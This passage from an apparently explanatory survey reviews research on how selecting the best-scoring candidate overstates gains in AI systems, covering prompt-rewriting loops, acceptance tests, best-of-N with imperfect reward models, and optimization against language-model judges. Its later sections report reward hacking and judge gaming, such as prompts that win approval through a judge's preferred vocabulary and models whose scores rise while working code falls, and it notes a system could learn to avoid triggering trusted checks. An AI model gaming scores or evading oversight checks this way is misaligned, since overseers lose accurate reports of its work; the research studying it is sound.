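In one of Bui and Mai's tests, two models each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own, but finished with 762 and 813 correct when reviewing a third model's answers, so their solo scores were a poor guide to which reviewer to choose. On these exam questions, the targeted audit needed 6.9% fewer keys than the best fixed order and chose a reviewer that was 2.94 percentage points more accurate than the one with the best solo score. On newly generated numerical reports, it needed only 1.2% fewer keys, another method used fewer keys than it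 did, and the reviewer it chose was no more accurate.

In their study of 48 forecast reports on Singapore's electricity demand, two procedures disagreed on five reports. Checking those five was enough to prove that the procedures had the same number of correct answers, but not to show that both were usually wrong. Checking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight. If the engineer tested only the claims that could affect tonight's choice, she would likewise not learn how often the claims were wrong overall.

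In *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback*, Wu (2026) combines the two purposes when the same choice recurs many times. In each round, the learner picks a configuration of an AI system, such as a prompt, and sees a diagnostic that is easy to obtain. It then decides whether to request a trusted assessment, and the total number of requests is strictly limited. The trusted assessments help to distinguish the configurations only for certain diagnostic results. The learner doesn't know which results these are, but it has a list of possible sets. If the list contains four sets that don't overlap, the learner has to spread its requests over all four, so only a quarter of them will be informative.

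An adaptive learner can concentrate on whichever observations currently look most useful, but it may then neglect the evidence that would correct an early mistake. Wu reserves a fixed share of the observations for a design that covers every possibility, much as the engineer reserves some tests for randomly chosen losers. This share guarantees a minimum amount of information, however the rest are chosen. If the share is a fifth, the worst-case guarantee needs about five times as many observations as it would if all of them followed the fixed design.

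In simulations, the mixed method lost less quality than the fixed design when the list of possibilities was exactly right, although the formal bound on its errors was loose. Replays of real AI tasks tested parts of the method but didn't validate the whole. Wu assumes that the distribution of diagnostics and their relation to the trusted assessments stay the same from round to round. This assumption would fail if a system learned which diagnostics lead to a trusted assessment and changed its outputs to avoid them.

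## Measurements on AI systems that select the best-scoring candidate

The errors in the running example have a known size, so its figures can be calculated. For real AI systems, several research teams have measured how far the winning candidate's score exceeds its true value. The study by Hu and Tang, cited earlier for several figures, comes closest to the engineer's situation and tests the overstatement formula directly.

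### A program that rewrites its own instructions

In these experiments, a language model answers questions under a written instruction, which starts as a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that it answered wrongly, then writes four new versions of the instruction. A program scores each version on a fixed set of selection questions, and the best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. This rule, simple acceptance, is the engineer's bar of 0. The new versions are the proposals, their scores are the claims, and the current instruction is the default.

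The true values are estimated from 600 held-out questions, which play no part in writing or choosing the instructions. Each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

The main experiments use small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The models sort questions by the kind of answer they need (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by topic (Banking77), or solve grade-school math problems (GSM8K).

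After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang pre-registered a larger study, fixing its hypotheses and design in writing before it began. For each of four pairings of model and task, they tried nine combinations of acceptance rule and number of selection questions (16, 64 or 256), with eight runs of 20 rounds per combination. The wrongly answered questions came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set made the scores more accurate without giving the model more to learn from. One flaw they disclose is that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the first run started, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

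### Measured progress and real progress

The table shows the results of simple acceptance, in percentage points. The excess is the final instruction's score on the selection questions minus its accuracy on the held-out questions. The real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction.

| Model and task | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
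|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four pairings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. More selection questions also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points over the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

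The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC at least three-quarters of first rewrites did. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, and the average rewrite was worse by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Using a model with 14 billion parameters to write the rewrites changed little. For the engineer's well-tuned program, 16% of rewrites are improvements, which is within the 4% to 39% range.

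Hu and Tang then compared the predicted overstatement with the observed one. They used a separate pilot to estimate the average quality and spread of proposals, and used the scores to estimate the size of the errors. The prediction strictly applies only to changes accepted in the first round, before the selection questions have been used to make any choice.

| Selection questions | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement |
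|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The formula was less accurate for individual pairings. With 16 questions, it predicted 5.9 points for the smaller model on TREC, where the observed figure was 1.9, and 7.0 points on Banking77, where the observed figure was 12.9. Each of these figures rests on only four to six accepted changes. The formula gave the right average size, but an overseer could not have relied on it for any one task.

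The formula was less accurate once the current instruction was itself a winner. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an earlier winner were overestimated by 5.2 points on average, compared with the formula's 9.7. The total excess still built up over a run, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten.

### Better bars, but no better runs

One remedy is to set a stricter test for accepting a new version. Hu and Tang tried a form of the corrected bar that allows for shared errors and uses a pilot to estimate the average and spread of proposals. They also tried select-then-confirm, which picks the best version on half of the selection questions and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half.

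Neither rule beat simple acceptance over whole runs. With 16 selection questions, the calibrated bar ended 2.1 points lower in held-out accuracy, averaged over 32 pairs of runs, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that could be chance. The calibrated bar did worst on GSM8K, where it lost 5.7 points and its pilot was a single run. A conventional significance test, which uses no pilot, lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC because it accepted almost no changes, with only two accepted across eight runs with the smaller model.

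This is awkward for the theory, because the same rules had worked on isolated decisions. Hu and Tang replayed single rounds from the exploratory runs, drawing fresh selection questions for each decision. With 16 questions, simple acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the calibrated bar did 0.77 points better than simple acceptance. Almost all of this advantage came from accepting fewer changes. The calibrated bar accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% under simple acceptance, but about the same share of the accepted changes were harmful (59% and 58%). With 128 questions, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points.

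The most likely explanation is lock-in. In a full run, the current instruction's inflated score is already a bar that new instructions must clear, so adding the calibrated bar rejects improvements that simple acceptance would have kept.

One exploratory test fits this account. When Hu and Tang drew new selection questions in every round, which removes the hidden bar, simple acceptance led to 33 changes over three runs instead of 16. The share of harmful changes rose from 25% to 39%, and the final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. But the test covered only one pairing with three runs, and the difference in harmful changes was not statistically significant.

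The result is evidence against using the corrected bar for repeated choices, but not against the overstatement formula, which did reasonably well where its assumptions held. If the five systems time their rewrites on new data every night, the engineer's situation is similar to the isolated decisions, and the bar should help her. If they keep using the same sample and she compares new claims with the installed program's winning score, her situation is closer to the full runs.

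The overseer would also need a good pilot to estimate the prior. When Hu and Tang took the prior from the same task but a different model, the calibrated bar still did well. When they took it from a different task, the bar avoided the losses of simple acceptance but was no better than the conventional test.

Another acceptance rule, PACE, appears in Shawn's paper *Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). Hu and Tang describe it as a betting game. The test starts with a stake of 1 and uses only the questions on which the new and current instructions produce different answers. On each one, it bets half its stake that the new instruction's answer is the right one. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The program accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, so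 it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however many questions the program uses before stopping.

To keep to its 5% limit, PACE requires a new version to have at least eight more wins than losses, which rarely happens with 16 questions. In the replay of single decisions, PACE gained 0.02 points per decision with 16 questions and 0.43 with 128, compared with 0.50 for simple acceptance. Like the error rate of a conventional test, the 5% limit no longer holds if the program first picks the best of four versions. It also fails if the program reuses the questions. Shawn found that, when no real improvements were available, simple acceptance made prompts worse over time. Hu and Tang saw the same in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

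### GEPA and MIPROv2

Developers already use software that improves instructions automatically. Hu and Tang tested two such programs, GEPA and MIPROv2, with newer Qwen models. A model with 4 billion parameters did the tasks, and one with 27 billion wrote the proposed instructions. GEPA rewrites an instruction based on its failures, scores the new versions on a validation set and returns the one with the best score. MIPROv2 first writes a fixed set of candidate instructions, then searches among them using validation scores.

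The table gives the average gain over the starting instruction across five runs. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 evaluations.

| Program and task | Validation questions | Measured gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
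| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's validation score on TREC overstated the gain by more than 26 points, yet the instruction it returned was about as good as the one it found with 256 questions. Shorter tests use less of the budget, so GEPA could try 91 programs instead of nine, and the wider search made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 had nearly the same candidates with either set, so only the accuracy of the scores changed, and the larger set doubled the real gain on TREC. An overseer with a fixed testing budget faces the same trade-off between more proposals and better measurements, but only better measurements give her an accurate forecast of the gain.

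The overstatement formula followed the overall pattern here but not the level. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA had already used the validation questions to decide which programs to build on. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 questions, the formula predicted 9.0 points and the observed figure was 5.5. Ties are one reason. A score out of 16 can take only 17 values, and in three of the ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates shared the top score and MIPROv2 simply kept the first, which was the starting instruction. (None of this casts doubt on the gains in GEPA's own paper, which come from separate test questions.)

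Starting from a better instruction made real improvements rarer but did not shrink the measured gains. When Hu and Tang restarted their loop from a competent instruction, only 5% of rewrites improved on it on TREC. With 16 selection questions, the measured gain on TREC averaged 14.8 points over eight runs, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the measured gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6.

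### Sixty-four fresh questions

Better acceptance rules did not help, but a small second measurement did. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions not used in the selection. For the 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the table compares this second measurement with two ways of using the existing scores. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

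| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Same, with each accepted gain discounted | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Discounting removed nearly all of the average error but left runs on some tasks 8.5 points too low and runs on others 5.8 points too high. All the candidates in a round share the remaining errors.

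Testing on fresh questions takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the run itself uses. Quadrupling the selection set to 64 questions would have added 3,840 evaluations, and the selection score would still have had a typical error of 9.0. Fresh questions are therefore a much more efficient way to measure the gain. They are still imprecise, because the real gain in these runs averaged only 6.2 points, about the size of their typical error. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred questions.

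*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same reporting problem, and its subtitle describes a correction for the winner's curse in "adaptive benchmarking". According to Hu and Tang, the paper measures how optimistic scores become when a search over prompts or programs reuses benchmark questions, and gives valid uncertainty ranges for the version that the developer finally deploys. Its method, SIREN, uses held-out data and assumes a fixed shortlist of candidates and stable selection. SIREN corrects the final score, whereas PACE decides which changes to accept along the way. Hu and Tang did not test SIREN.

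### Best-of-N selection by an imperfect scorer

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use many candidates. A language model writes N answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest rating. The scorer is often a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated one reward model's scores as the true scores and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, its scores kept rising, while the true scores rose at first and then fell.

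The normal model from earlier sections does not predict a fall. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that when scores and true values are jointly normal, the winner's average true advantage is the expected maximum $\kappa$ times $\rho$, the correlation between scores and true values. In their simulation, with 20,000 trials per setting, a scorer with a correlation of 0.5 realized 50.2% of the possible gain when N was 4,096. In the running example, the correlation between claims and true values is 0.71, so the engineer's improvement over an average rewrite is 71% of what she would get with perfect claims.

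A weak scorer can make up for its errors by choosing from many more candidates. For large N, a scorer with correlation $\rho$ needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect scorer with N. At a correlation of 0.5, this formula gives 10,000 candidates to match a perfect scorer with ten, but the exact figure is about 570. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that the approximation is very inaccurate at practical values of N.

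They also report that the rule failed outside the normal model, predicting too much gain in one case and too little in another. When they replaced the simulated scores with a scorer for short computer programs, the measured correlation was about 0.50, but selection realized only 32% of the possible gain. Language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, but realized 74% of the gain with 32 candidates. An ordinary correlation measures how well a scorer does across all answers, while best-of-N depends on how well it ranks the top few. A version of the rule based on ranks predicted the real judges' results to within about 4%.

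#### A scorer that is wrong only at the top

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built a scorer that is accurate except for the answers it rates highest. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and rated them with a reward model. They set each answer's true value equal to its rating, except above a cutoff near the top of the range, where a higher rating meant a lower true value.

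Best-of-N worked well with few candidates. As N grew, the winner's rating kept rising, but its true value peaked and then fell. A small flaw in the ratings is enough to cause this. If only the top 5% of answers are affected, the winner comes from that range about half the time with 14 candidates and 92% of the time with 50.

Drawing an answer at random, with higher-rated answers more likely to be drawn, did better than always taking the top-rated one. With the top 5% affected, a well-tuned version of this rule had a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 candidates upward. If the raw rating is sometimes worthless at the very top, as in the example with the crashed timing scripts, an overseer does better not to push for the highest possible rating.

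Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, for best-of-N and a family of similar methods, the average true value has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their name for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the theorem also allows the true value to rise throughout. Because there is at most one peak, a sample of answers with known true values is enough to find the best number of candidates. The engineer would have to run full tests to get those values.

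Their other experiment used reward models whose flaws arose in training rather than by design. They trained small reward models on up to 80,000 comparisons labeled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to rank 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small models showed the same rise and fall, and tuning the strength of selection avoided the fall. Others disagreed with the larger model throughout, and for those it was best not to select at all.

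#### Marking down unusual answers

An overseer who can't test anything might still mark down answers that look unfamiliar to the scorer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the method uses the size of the error as a penalty on the rating. The table gives the percentage of questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly with the best number of candidates and with 512.

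| Questions | Method | Best N | 512 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Rating only | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Rating with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| BigBench-Hard | Rating only | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Rating with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty only | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty stopped most of the decline. In one example, the highest-rated of 1,000 answers was long and wrong. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

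BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning problems, many unlike the math problems on which Yu and colleagues trained the penalty. On these problems, selecting by the rating among many candidates did worse than ignoring the rating, which worked best. Ignoring the rating amounts to giving the claim a weight of zero. The penalty also applies to anything unfamiliar, so it would count against a radical rewrite that really does save eight hours. These tests may understate that drawback, because a correct answer to an exam question usually looks like other correct answers.

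### Selection that produced more true claims

Yang and Shi (2026) give evidence in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* that selection can help even when nobody tests the candidates first. They asked language models for hypotheses about a table that lists the performance of every neural network in a small family. A hypothesis might be that one change to a network raises accuracy more when another component is present. The table determines exactly whether each such claim is true, and only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are.

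In the baseline, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet wrote ten claims in one call. In the alternative, it drafted 30 and picked ten in a separate call, with an instruction to keep claims that it believed but that other models would doubt. Yang and Shi counted how many more claims were true than a panel of other language models would have expected. Selection raised this excess by 1.77 claims per run, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. Selection also beat a random choice from the same drafts by 1.55 claims, so drafting more claims does not explain the result.

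Yang and Shi noticed this procedure because it was the best of 19 evaluations, so their own result was subject to the optimizer's curse. To guard against this, they pre-registered the comparison and confirmed it in 24 new runs. The effect still concerns only one model and one table, and about ten recurring claims account for most of it. Allowing for that recurrence widens the 90% interval from 1.30–2.25 to 0.38–3.30.

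These results don't conflict with the optimizer's curse, because Yang and Shi measured whether the chosen claims were true, not whether Sonnet was overconfident about them.

### Scores as a target

In each of these experiments, one model at a time produced the competing candidates, and it had nothing to gain from having a particular one chosen. Either an outside test or scorer rated the candidates, or the model picked among its own drafts. None of the experiments had rival systems that stated values for their own proposals and had a stake in winning. The nearest evidence on that situation comes from cases where someone optimized a system against a judge.

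In the same study, Yang and Shi let an optimizer adjust the procedure for writing hypotheses to raise a language-model judge's ratings of their novelty and quality. The ratings rose for all three generators and on both benchmarks, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The study tested only one procedure from one run of the optimizer, but the drop appeared in every comparison.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar incident in a working system. A rewritten prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

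Selection may mislead a judge even without deliberate persuasion. When Reddy M and Karmakar instructed a language model to write code that would win over a weak judge, the judge's scores did not rise. But when they searched through honest answers for the ones the judge overrated most, selection alone produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the actual test results.

Training on the score exerts more pressure than a single instruction. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed scorer, its scores rose while the share of its code that worked fell by 90%. In another arm, they refitted the same scorer during training, using real test results for a tenth of the answers, and the model ended with about six times as much working code as with the fixed scorer. Refitting with another language model's verdicts on the same budget worked less well.
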